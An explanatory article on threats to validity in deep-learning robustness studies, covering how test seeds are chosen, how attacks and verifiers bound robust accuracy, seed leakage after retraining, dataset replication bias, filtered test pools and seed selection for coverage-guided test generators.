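# Threats to validity in studies of deep-learning robustness: choosing seeds, handling wrong predictions and sampling test data

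## What a robustness study measures and how its conclusions can go wrong

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. One common task is image classification, in which the network receives a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". A network can label ordinary pictures very well and still fail when someone changes a picture so slightly that a person would give it the same label as before. Researchers call the change a perturbation, the changed picture that causes the failure an adversarial example, and the ability to withstand such changes robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three reasons for measuring robustness. Attackers may exploit the weakness. Rare accidents may trigger failures that random testing would miss. The gap between machine and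 human performance is also far larger on adversarial examples than on ordinary pictures.

To measure a network's robustness, researchers pick some inputs, perturb them and calculate the percentage of predictions that hold. This percentage depends on how they pick the inputs and count the predictions as well as on the network, so a mistake in either step can lead to a confident but false conclusion. Methodologists call any specific way a study might be wrong a threat to validity.

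### One study from start to finish

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) experimented on networks small enough to show the whole procedure. They mainly used MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 labelled test images. Those test images were their pool, the whole collection from which a study takes inputs to perturb. Each input taken is called a test seed. Tjeng and colleagues used every image in the pool as a seed, so they did no sampling. Studies with fewer resources perturb only some of the pool.

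One classifier in the study had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and a further layer of 100 units. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, and the study allowed perturbations that changed each pixel by up to 0.4. This limit is large, and the network had been specially trained to withstand such perturbations. Some limit is always necessary because an unlimited perturbation could turn a 3 into an 8, and the network should then change its answer.

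The study yields two basic quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all tested inputs that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. For n seeds x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, a network f and a set Δ of allowed perturbations:

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

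The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Since Δ includes the perturbation that changes nothing, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. An image that the network mislabels without any perturbation counts as a failure in both.

The second formula combines an average over seeds with a worst case within each seed, and the two parts need different methods. A random sample of seeds can estimate the average, but random sampling is nearly useless for finding the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. The worst case therefore requires searching for a bad perturbation or proving that none exists.

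### Attacks and proofs as bounds

An attack searches for a change to the seed, within a set limit, that makes the network label it wrongly. The standard attack in the MNIST study, projected gradient descent, alters the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. If the attack produces a wrong label, the seed is not robust. If it fails, the seed may still not be robust, since a better search might have succeeded. The seeds that survive an attack include all the robust ones and possibly some others, so their share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

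Proof-based evaluation can underestimate robustness. A verifier checks all allowed perturbations of a seed at once and certifies the seed if it can prove that none of them changes the label to a wrong one. To run faster, many verifiers analyze a simplified set of outputs that is larger than the set the network can actually produce. Such a verifier can fail to certify a seed that is robust, so the share of certified seeds, called certified robustness, is a lower bound on the share of robust seeds.

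Tjeng and colleagues had a third instrument, a verifier that works with the exact set of outputs. Given enough time it returns either a certificate or an adversarial example for every seed, and for this network it finished on all 10,000. Their results, converted from error rates to accuracies, show how far apart the bounds can lie:

| Quantity for the same network and the same 10,000 seeds | Share | Images |
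|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.87% | 7,387 |
| Survived the attack (upper bound) | 60.78% | 6,078 |
| Exact robust accuracy | 51.02% | 5,102 |
| Certified by the best earlier proof method (lower bound) | 37.51% | 3,751 |

The attack missed 976 images on which an adversarial example existed, and the earlier proof method failed to certify 1,351 images that were robust. The attack alone would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by almost ten points. For a network of the same design, trained and tested with a tighter limit of 0.1, the overstatement was only 0.27 points. These networks are old and tiny, so the size of their gaps does not indicate the size of the gap for a modern network. The direction of the error, however, is the same for any network because it follows from the logic of search and proof.

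Readers should also check whether a paper reports accuracy or error, because an upper bound on one gives a lower bound on the other. Adversarial examples give a lower bound on error, and certificates give an upper bound. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), for example, subtracts Tjeng and colleagues' upper bound on error from 100% to get a lower bound on robustness.

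A network's exact robustness can rarely be computed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, in effect intractable in the worst case, even for a network with a single layer. Proofs are of limited help for networks that were not designed with proof in mind. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports very loose certified bounds for both normally trained networks and those trained on adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, therefore publishes only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the seeds that the earlier ones failed to break.

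On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the top entry that Croce and colleagues showed had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% robust accuracy, which one additional attack lowered to 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 models from the ranking, reports 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Both robust figures were measured under the same limit, 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and a stronger attack could lower both.

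A study that runs several attacks should combine their results seed by seed, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% of the images unbroken, so a study that reports the lower of the two averages will report 60%. Only 30 images withstood both attacks, so these results already support an upper bound of 30% on robustness.

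All of these bounds apply only to the seeds tested. Carlini and colleagues stress this for proofs, which typically cover a specific set of examples and guarantee nothing about others. The same holds for attacks. On a sample of 50 seeds, the surviving share is an upper bound on robust accuracy for those 50, but by chance it may lie below the true robust accuracy of the pool they were drawn from. Because this error comes from sampling, a stronger attack does not reduce it. A larger sample can, but it does not correct for a weak attack.

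### Test seeds and random seeds

The word "seed" has two meanings in this literature, and both can occur in the same paper. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues use it for an existing input from which a testing method generates new ones, as in "test seed". A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It fixes, for instance, the initial state of a network before training, and two networks that differ only in their random seed can end up with different accuracies. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tests up to 10,000 random seeds on CIFAR-10 to measure how much the choice affects accuracy.

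Random seeds and test seeds can both matter in one experiment, since a random seed often determines which test seeds the computer draws from the pool. Fixing the random seed lets another laboratory repeat the draw exactly, but it does not correct an unlucky draw. *DeepMutation* (2018), a study of how to judge the quality of test data, sensibly treats repeatability and sampling chance separately. It fixed the random seeds of the training programs, and to deal with chance in the choice of data, it repeated the sampling five times and averaged the results.

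### Estimating, finding failures and comparing

A set of test seeds that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. In an invented pool of 10,000 images, 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 are difficult (blurred or oddly framed, for example). The network's robust accuracy is 60% on the ordinary images and 10% on the difficult ones, so it is 55% on the whole pool.

A researcher who wants to estimate the pool's robust accuracy of 55% needs representative seeds, which a simple random draw can provide. A hundred seeds drawn this way will contain about 45 failures. An engineer who wants failures to learn from should draw the hundred from the difficult images instead, and will collect about 90. That selection suits the engineer's purpose, but reporting the result as a robust accuracy of 10% would be misleading because the seeds don't represent the pool.

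Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, describe this conflict for ordinary accuracy, using older terms from software testing. Operational testing estimates how a system will perform in use, so it needs a representative sample. Debug testing looks for faults to repair, so it needs as many failing inputs as possible. A representative sample contains failures in roughly the same proportion as the pool, so with a good network most of the effort goes into tests that pass. Guerriero and colleagues show that a sampler can favour likely failures and still give an unbiased estimate, provided the estimator corrects for the uneven sampling. Without the correction, the failure rate depends on how the inputs were chosen as well as on the network. Many test generators, programs that mutate seeds in search of failures, are meant for debug testing, so failure rates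 calculated from their output call for the same caution.

Two networks should be compared on the same seeds. Suppose both face the same 200 seeds under the same attack, and both withstand it on 150 and fail on 30. They differ only on the remaining 20, where one withstands the attack on 15 and the other on 5, giving robust accuracies of 82.5% and 77.5%. If each network had its own 200 seeds, a five-point difference might arise because one set contained easier images, an explanation that shared seeds rule out. The comparison is fair even if the seeds do not represent the pool, but its result then applies only to images like those tested. A network that is more robust on blurred images may be less robust on sharp ones. Comparing how well two testing tools expose failures likewise requires the same seeds and the same budget of time or attempts.

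### Four kinds of validity

Empirical software research sorts threats to validity into four kinds. *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, by Cruzes and ben Othmane, traces the scheme to the methodologists Campbell and Stanley, who distinguished internal from external validity in 1963. Cook and Campbell added construct and conclusion validity in 1979. Software engineers adopted all four kinds and usually cite *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, by Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues (2000), as the authority on them.

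Construct validity concerns whether a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The treatment of wrong predictions affects this, as the MNIST network above shows. Its exact robust error was 48.98%, but it mislabelled 26.13% of the images without any perturbation. Perturbation turned a right answer into a wrong one on another 22.85% of the images, which is less than half of the total error. The robust error, though correct, therefore overstates the damage that perturbation does. Attack success rate can cause a similar confusion. Under the definition in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), it equals one minus robust accuracy only for a network with perfect clean accuracy.

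A study has internal validity when the cause it names actually produced the effect. Suppose researchers perturb a set of seeds, retrain the network on the results, and measure the improvement on those same seeds. The score may rise because the network has become more robust, or because it was retrained on versions of these images. Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers on deep-learning testing from leading software-engineering venues. In nine of them, researchers retrained a network, and in seven of those nine, they evaluated it on the same seeds used to generate the retraining data.

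External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the study's own setting. It is limited by the pool from which the test inputs are drawn. A certificate for 5,102 MNIST digits does not cover the new digits that a bank's scanner will read. Guerriero and colleagues warn that if the inputs a network receives in use drift away from those in the test, its measured accuracy may be well above what its users experience. Even a perfectly random sample does not prevent this, because it cannot include kinds of input that the pool lacks.

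Conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the inferences drawn from them, and the classic threat to it is too small a sample. In one of its analyses, *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) applied the attacks to only 10 images to save computation, so each image changes a percentage by ten points. The paper notes that the results agreed with correlations computed on 200 adversarial inputs, which is some reassurance. A more usual way to address chance variation is to repeat the sampling. *LaF* (2022), which presents a method for choosing among trained networks without labelled data, repeated the sampling in its baseline methods 50 times and reported averages and standard deviations.

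Authors do not apply the four labels consistently. *LaF* lists the randomness of sampling as a construct threat, and *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* lists its ten images as an internal one, although both concern how much the data can support. The problem is not limited to machine learning. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) examined the passages on construct validity in 83 articles reporting software experiments with human participants, and found that three-fifths of the text segments dealt with something else. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018) criticizes the frequent use of the four categories as a "quick fix" at the end of a paper. Some inconsistency is understandable, because the boundaries between the categories have moved. Cook and Campbell counted "hypothesis guessing", where participants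 try to work out what the experimenter expects, as a construct threat in 1979 but no longer did by 2002. A concern about testing too few seeds may therefore appear under any of the headings, so a reader looking for it needs to check a study's whole discussion of threats.

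## Choosing the data from which test seeds are drawn

Researchers testing a network can usually draw seeds from its training data, the validation data that guided its developers' decisions, a public test set, and sometimes inputs recorded where the network is in use. The source of the seeds determines what the resulting percentage describes, but readers cannot tell the source from the percentage alone, because the attack and the arithmetic are the same in every case.

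### Training, validation, test and field data

Training data are the weakest source of seeds for measuring robustness. Training adjusts the network until it labels these examples correctly, and adversarial training, which also uses perturbed inputs, does the same for their close neighbours. High robust accuracy on training seeds may therefore reflect memorization and is not evidence of robustness on other images. Low robust accuracy is more informative, because a network that fails near images it was trained on is unlikely to do better near new ones. However, an engineer who repairs a network by retraining it on perturbed seeds should take those seeds from the training set, as Ghamizi and colleagues recommend, so that the test set remains unused until the final measurement.

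Developers use validation data to choose among versions of a network, even though they don't fit the network to those data. Suppose a team trains twenty versions that all have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and scores each on 1,000 validation images. The scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 63% on average, and the team would keep that version and overestimate its robust accuracy by about three points. Validation data are therefore suitable for tuning an attack or a defence, but the final result needs other seeds. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls the mistake of tuning settings or thresholds on the test data "biased parameter selection".

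Whether a dataset is called a validation set or a test set does not show how people have used it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it treats the two terms as synonyms when discussing ImageNet. A reader should ask which decisions the developers based on the images.

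A public test set makes studies easier to compare, because every laboratory can perturb the same seeds. But many laboratories have looked at those seeds for years, so a researcher who never trains on the test images may still borrow a network design that became popular because it did well on them. When a study relies on a well-known dataset, Arp and colleagues advise adding more recent data from the same application area.

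Field data are the inputs a network receives in use, and only they directly support a claim about its performance in use. That claim covers only the place and period in which the data were recorded. Field inputs are usually unlabelled, and privacy concerns may prevent the researcher from keeping or sharing them, which makes the result hard for others to check. A study can reasonably compare networks on a public test set and use a smaller field sample to check whether they perform at a similar level in use.

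### Retraining and testing on the same seeds

Reusing retraining seeds for evaluation is common in at least one research community. Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers from a collection of 86 published from 2018 to 2022, which they had found mainly by keyword search and by following up the methods used as comparisons in the papers. Nine of the 30 retrained a network. Seven of these reused the retraining seeds for evaluation, and the other two kept part of the test set separate. None followed the practice that Ghamizi and colleagues consider ideal, which is to take retraining seeds from the training set and use the test set only for evaluation.

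Holding out part of the test set prevents direct reuse. But the network has then trained on the rest, so nobody can fairly compare its score on the full public test set with published results. Nine papers are a small basis for a general rate, and the counts cover practice only up to 2022.

Reusing seeds inflates the result because a slightly perturbed photograph of a truck is almost the same photograph. A network retrained on it learns about that truck and may be no better with others.

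To find out how much this matters, Ghamizi and colleagues took trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and continued training them for 40 passes through the data. In the clean version, they kept half of the training set unchanged. From the other half, they used only seeds chosen using a selection metric, together with adversarial examples made from those seeds. One metric was neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's internal units a set of inputs activates. They then ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and compared the results with those of a version in which seeds leaked from retraining into evaluation. The table gives robust accuracy after retraining with seeds chosen by neuron coverage. The first column uses Ghamizi and colleagues' names for the networks.

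| Network | Before retraining | Retrained without leakage | Retrained with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 57.0% | 87.4% |

The Standard network had no protection against attacks, so almost any retraining on adversarial examples would help it. The other three had already undergone adversarial training. Retraining each of them without leakage lowered its robust accuracy, while retraining with leakage appeared to raise it. A researcher who reused the seeds would therefore have recommended retraining these three networks, even though it made them less robust.

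Leakage raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 38.6 points in all twelve combinations of these four networks and three metrics. The largest increase, from 57.6% to 96.2%, was for Gowal28 with seeds selected using DeepGini, a metric that favours inputs on which the network is undecided. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reached only 75.28% under the same perturbation limit. Readers should check for reused seeds when a retrained network beats the best published figure by twenty points.

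The small differences are less reliable. With 1,000 test images, a share near 50% is uncertain by about three points in either direction. The 12.3-point difference between the two retrained Carmon networks is far larger than chance would produce, but the smallest difference, 1.3 points, could easily be chance. Ghamizi and colleagues report that five repeated runs varied by less than 1%, but repeating a run on the same images does not reduce this uncertainty. The Carmon network's apparent gain from 59.5% to 62.7% is also doubtful because the starting figure matches the one Ghamizi and colleagues give for the full test set, so the two figures probably come from different sets of images. Because they describe the leaky version only briefly, it is also hard to rule out that something besides the seeds changed. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the inflation than on its existence,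 since all twelve differences are in the same direction and several are very large.

### Bias from the way a pool was built

Even seeds that were not used to train a network come from a pool that somebody selected. Recht and colleagues examined the effect of this selection by following the original recipes to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images). For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the original source, a larger collection called Tiny Images, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they again used the original source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and restricted the photographs to a similar period. They also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as the original ImageNet team had done.

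Every network did worse on the new images. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. To separate the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the populations of images from which the two selection procedures in effect drew them. If E is a network's error rate, then

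E(S) − E(S′) = [E(S) − E(D)] + [E(D) − E(D′)] + [E(D′) − E(S′)]

The last bracketed term is the ordinary sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, this error should rarely exceed one percentage point, so it cannot explain an eleven-point drop.

The first bracket measures adaptation to the old test set. If years of tuning had fitted networks to those particular images, the later, more heavily tuned networks should have lost some of their advantage on new ones. Recht and colleagues instead found that a one-point gain on the old test set went with a gain on the new one of about 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. These results make tuning an unlikely explanation for most of the drop, although, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, they do not exclude adaptation that lowers every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

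The remaining explanation is the middle bracket, a difference between the populations. Recht and colleagues tested it by drawing three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate photographs. Each photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it when asked to find images of a given class. A clear picture of a goldfish has a higher selection frequency than one of a small goldfish behind reflections. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in these measurements.

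| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The photographs in all three sets came from the same website, and the researchers had removed incorrect images by hand. Yet changing the rule for selecting images changed average accuracy by almost 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the modern networks in the study. A robustness study that collects its own images can therefore get better results by keeping only those that annotators find obvious, without changing the network or the attack.

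Adversarial training gave no protection against this change of pool. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and its clean accuracy on the new images matched the trend among the other networks almost exactly. Resistance to tiny pixel changes is a different property from resistance to somewhat harder photographs. The drop in clean accuracy still matters for robustness figures, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The experiment does not show whether rankings by robust accuracy would be as stable under a change of pool as rankings by clean accuracy were.

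### Noise in the selection statistic

The first row of the table is puzzling. If the new images matched the old ones in selection frequency, and selection frequency predicts accuracy so well, the networks should have done about equally well on both. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the discrepancy to noise in the measurement of selection frequency.

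They explain the mechanism with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone who wants to pick coins from B that match those in A flips each coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times and so look exactly like a coin from A. But it is still fair, and in the next ten flips it will land heads about five times.

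Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each photograph, so chance affected its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. A frequency of 0.8 could belong to a photograph that nine workers in ten would pick in the long run, or to one that only seven in ten would pick. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A Flickr photograph with a frequency of 0.8 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same frequency to be a mediocre image that was picked more often than usual by chance. Matching the two sets on observed frequency gave the new set images that were harder than their frequencies indicated, even though each frequency was an unbiased estimate for its own image.

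Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simplified model. True selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which lies somewhat higher, among the original images. With n workers per image, the matched set has this distribution:

n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β)

The set is a mixture of the wanted distribution and the raw candidates. If α and β are both 2, the wanted distribution has a weight of 10/14, or 71%, with ten workers and 91% with forty. No finite number of workers removes the raw candidates' share completely. These numbers are illustrative, but the original data behaved in the same way. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

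They also collected 40 fresh judgements per image. In these, the original images averaged 85.2% and the new, matched images 80.7%, whereas the new images had appeared to be two points ahead in the data used for matching. Overall levels also rose, probably because the new experiment screened its workers. Screening should hardly affect the gap between the sets, though, because the workers could not tell which set an image came from.

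Finally, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what accuracy would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the fresh measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because forty judgements still give a noisy measurement, they then corrected for the remaining noise. The jackknife, a standard technique that recalculates an estimate with one observation left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6. The margin of error was ±1.0 points for the original drop and ±1.5 for the 3.6-point estimate.

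The remaining 3.6 points may have several causes. The correction does not model the tendency of some workers to accept more images than others regardless of content. The original images had also passed two rounds of judgement several years apart, and the new ones only one. Real differences between the photographs and adaptation to the old test set are also possible causes. The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments. After the correction, each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so later networks no longer show a growing advantage, although they show no clear loss either.

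The same bias can arise whenever researchers match pools on a noisy score, such as when they choose street photographs that annotators rate as equal in difficulty to the images in a public benchmark. Researchers can detect the bias with a second, independent set of ratings, but not with the scores they used for selection, as the coin example shows. Engstrom and colleagues compared the ratings used for selection with ratings they had held back, and found that the selection ratings overstated the true average by two to three points.

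### Pools filtered by a model's errors

Some researchers make a pool harder by removing every image that a particular network labels correctly. This suits a search for failures, but it distorts comparisons between networks. Suppose networks A and B each mislabel 1,000 images in a pool of 10,000, and 400 of these images are the same. Both have 90% clean accuracy. If a researcher keeps only the images that A mislabels, A scores 0% on the new pool and B scores 60%. Filtering with B reverses the result. Keeping every image that at least one of them mislabels gives a pool of 1,600, on which both score 37.5%. This is fair to A and B, but a third network that was not used in the filtering would still have an advantage.

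*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a widely used pool of this kind. The researchers downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, on ten crops of each. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. The researchers then limited how often the same confusion could occur, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of these by hand. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total, and the researchers estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly.

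By construction, the two networks used to filter ImageNet-A classify almost none of its images correctly. Other networks did badly too. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the filtering, scored about 2%, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard images of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably conclude that image classifiers of the time shared many weaknesses. The filter's unfairness to ResNet-50 at the time was therefore at most a couple of percentage points against a network like DenseNet-121. This unfairness can grow when later networks make different mistakes, because their lead over ResNet-50 then combines real progress with the effect of the filter. ImageNet-A is also a poor source of seeds for attacking a network that scores 2%, because the attacker has almost no correct predictions to overturn.

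The disadvantage is easier to see with language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test data for four language-understanding tasks with each of 18 models in turn. Their method, adapted from an algorithm called AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples. It treats an example as easy if enough of these classifiers get it right, removes the easy examples, and repeats the process until few remain.

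Stronger filtering models produced harder test sets for nearly all the models. On MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models depended on which one had filtered the data. When a model was tested on data filtered with its own pretrained base, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The tested models had been trained separately from the filtering models, so the disadvantage also applies to other networks that share the filtering model's pretrained base.

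Phang and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings partly to closely spaced scores. After heavy filtering on MNLI, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. This does not explain why models so consistently fell on data filtered with their own base model. Filtering also favoured examples on which annotators had disagreed, some of which may be mislabelled. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how difficult the data are. They suggest that filtering with several models might spread the disadvantage, though it would take more resources. Their evidence comes from language tasks, and errors on filtered images seem to carry over between networks more reliably. A comparison of image classifiers should still disclose which network filtered the pool and mark the results of related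 networks.

### Test data and field data

Public test sets often differ from field data because convenience influenced which data were collected. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ImageNet test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups. A camera on a vehicle will record many objects that are distant, partly hidden or badly lit. A network's robust accuracy on the close-ups does not measure how well it handles perturbed versions of these scenes.

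The clearest measurements of how far a convenient pool of data can mislead come from computer security. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third settled disputes. Sampling bias, meaning that the data do not adequately represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. At least some data snooping, the use of information in training that would not be available in practice, was present in 73%. More than half of the papers evaluated their systems only in the laboratory without adequately discussing the practical limits. The 30 papers were chosen as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages are a rough guide to the field.

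An experiment with Android apps shows how a good result can conceal sampling bias. In AndroZoo, a large public collection, most apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who draws harmless apps and malware without regard to origin will therefore tend to get them from different stores. Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, then added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other.

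They trained and tested two detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS, on each dataset. The share of malware that DREBIN caught fell from 96.4% with the mixed stores to 84.6% when all apps came from Google Play. For OPSEQS, it fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. The address of Google Play was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, which suggests that the detectors had partly learned to recognize the store. Overall accuracy hardly reflected the drop in detection. DREBIN's fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless and it still labelled most of those correctly.

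This experiment did not test either detector against deliberate perturbations, but a robustness study on the mixed dataset would have the same flaw. Its seeds would include malware that the detector recognizes by origin. If the perturbations did not change the traces of origin, the detector might withstand them by relying on those traces, which would not help it detect malware in Google Play.

Time creates a similar gap. Malware changes as its writers respond to detection, so a random split of several years' data lets a detector train on apps that are newer than some of the apps it is tested on. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping. A study of future performance should use seeds that are newer than all the training data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, still recommends reading Arp and colleagues' list of pitfalls before designing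 an experiment.

Researchers often cannot obtain a representative field sample. In that case, Arp and colleagues suggest constructing several plausible versions of the real data and analyzing each separately. They also warn against merging incompatible sources into one dataset. For a robustness study, this means reporting a separate figure for each source of seeds. Suppose a network has 70% robust accuracy on photographs from one camera and 40% on those from another. If each camera supplies half the seeds, the average is 55%, which is not the network's accuracy on either camera's photographs and would change with the proportion of seeds from each.

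## Selecting seeds for an automatic test generator

A pool of test images is usually too large for an automatic test generator to process in full, so a researcher must choose which images to use as seeds, or starting points. Developers have mostly chosen seeds at random, and in very different numbers. The original experiments used 2,000 seeds for DeepXplore, 1,000 for DeepHunter and 100 for DeepTest. The choice of seeds can multiply the number of failures a generator finds and change which of two generators looks better.

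### How coverage-guided testing works

Many generators adapt fuzzing, which looks for bugs in ordinary software by feeding it randomly altered inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this adaptation. Coverage measures how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests has exercised. The simplest version, neuron coverage, counts a neuron, or internal unit, as activated once its output exceeds a chosen threshold. A finer version, k-multisection neuron coverage (here called "section coverage"), divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections, often 1,000, and gives the share of sections that the tests have reached.

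*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) puts the initial seeds in a queue, picks some of them, and alters each one many times by, for example, changing its brightness, blurring it or rotating it. It then checks whether the network still gives each altered image, or mutant, the label of the original. If not, the tool records a failure and does not mutate that image again. If the remaining mutants raise coverage, they join the queue as new seeds; otherwise the tool discards them. The loop repeats until it reaches a coverage target or runs out of time or iterations. This method assumes that the alterations leave the correct label unchanged, which is not true of every mutant.

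The rule for keeping mutants can determine whether a run finds any failures. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network. It found about 7,000 failures when guided by section coverage and none when guided by neuron coverage. In the neuron-coverage run, no mutant activated a new neuron after 24 batches, so the queue stopped growing. Every later mutant was one small mutation away from an image already in the queue, which was rarely enough to change the label.

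The researcher chooses an initial set of seeds before the run. During the run, the tool repeatedly chooses which seed in the queue to mutate next, which is called scheduling. Some papers use "seed selection" to mean choosing the initial set, and others use it to mean scheduling.

### Choosing the initial set

Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat the choice of the initial set as an optimization problem. Let I be the pool, f the network, T the tool and t the time budget. The tool turns a seed set C into a set of tests T(f, C, t), and G scores those tests on the researcher's goal, such as the number of failures. The best seed set is then

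C* = argmax over C ⊆ I of G(T(f, C, t))

Nobody can test every possible set of seeds, because there are about 10⁴²⁴ ways to choose 200 images from 10,000 and scoring each set requires a full run of the tool. Zhi and colleagues therefore developed five strategies that choose seeds by properties calculated before the tool runs.

One strategy maximizes coverage by first choosing the image that covers the most neurons or sections, then repeatedly adding the image that covers the most new ones, until the chosen images cover everything the pool covers. With five sections per neuron, 154 of the MNIST test images were enough.

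Another approach tries to find failures by using the network's uncertainty to choose seeds. Its main measure is the gap between the two highest probabilities the network assigns, here called the margin. An image with probabilities of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog" has a margin of 0.04, so a small change to the image may change the prediction. Zhi and colleagues compared seeds with the lowest margins, seeds with the highest, and seeds spread evenly over the range. They made the same comparison using a measure of how unusual an image is relative to the training data.

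The gradient strategy is meant to improve robustness after retraining. It picks images around which the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rises most steeply. The remaining two strategies combine coverage, margin and gradient. One ranks images on all three measures together and favors an image if every other image that scores better on one measure scores worse on another. The other starts with the images selected for coverage and fills the remaining places by margin and gradient.

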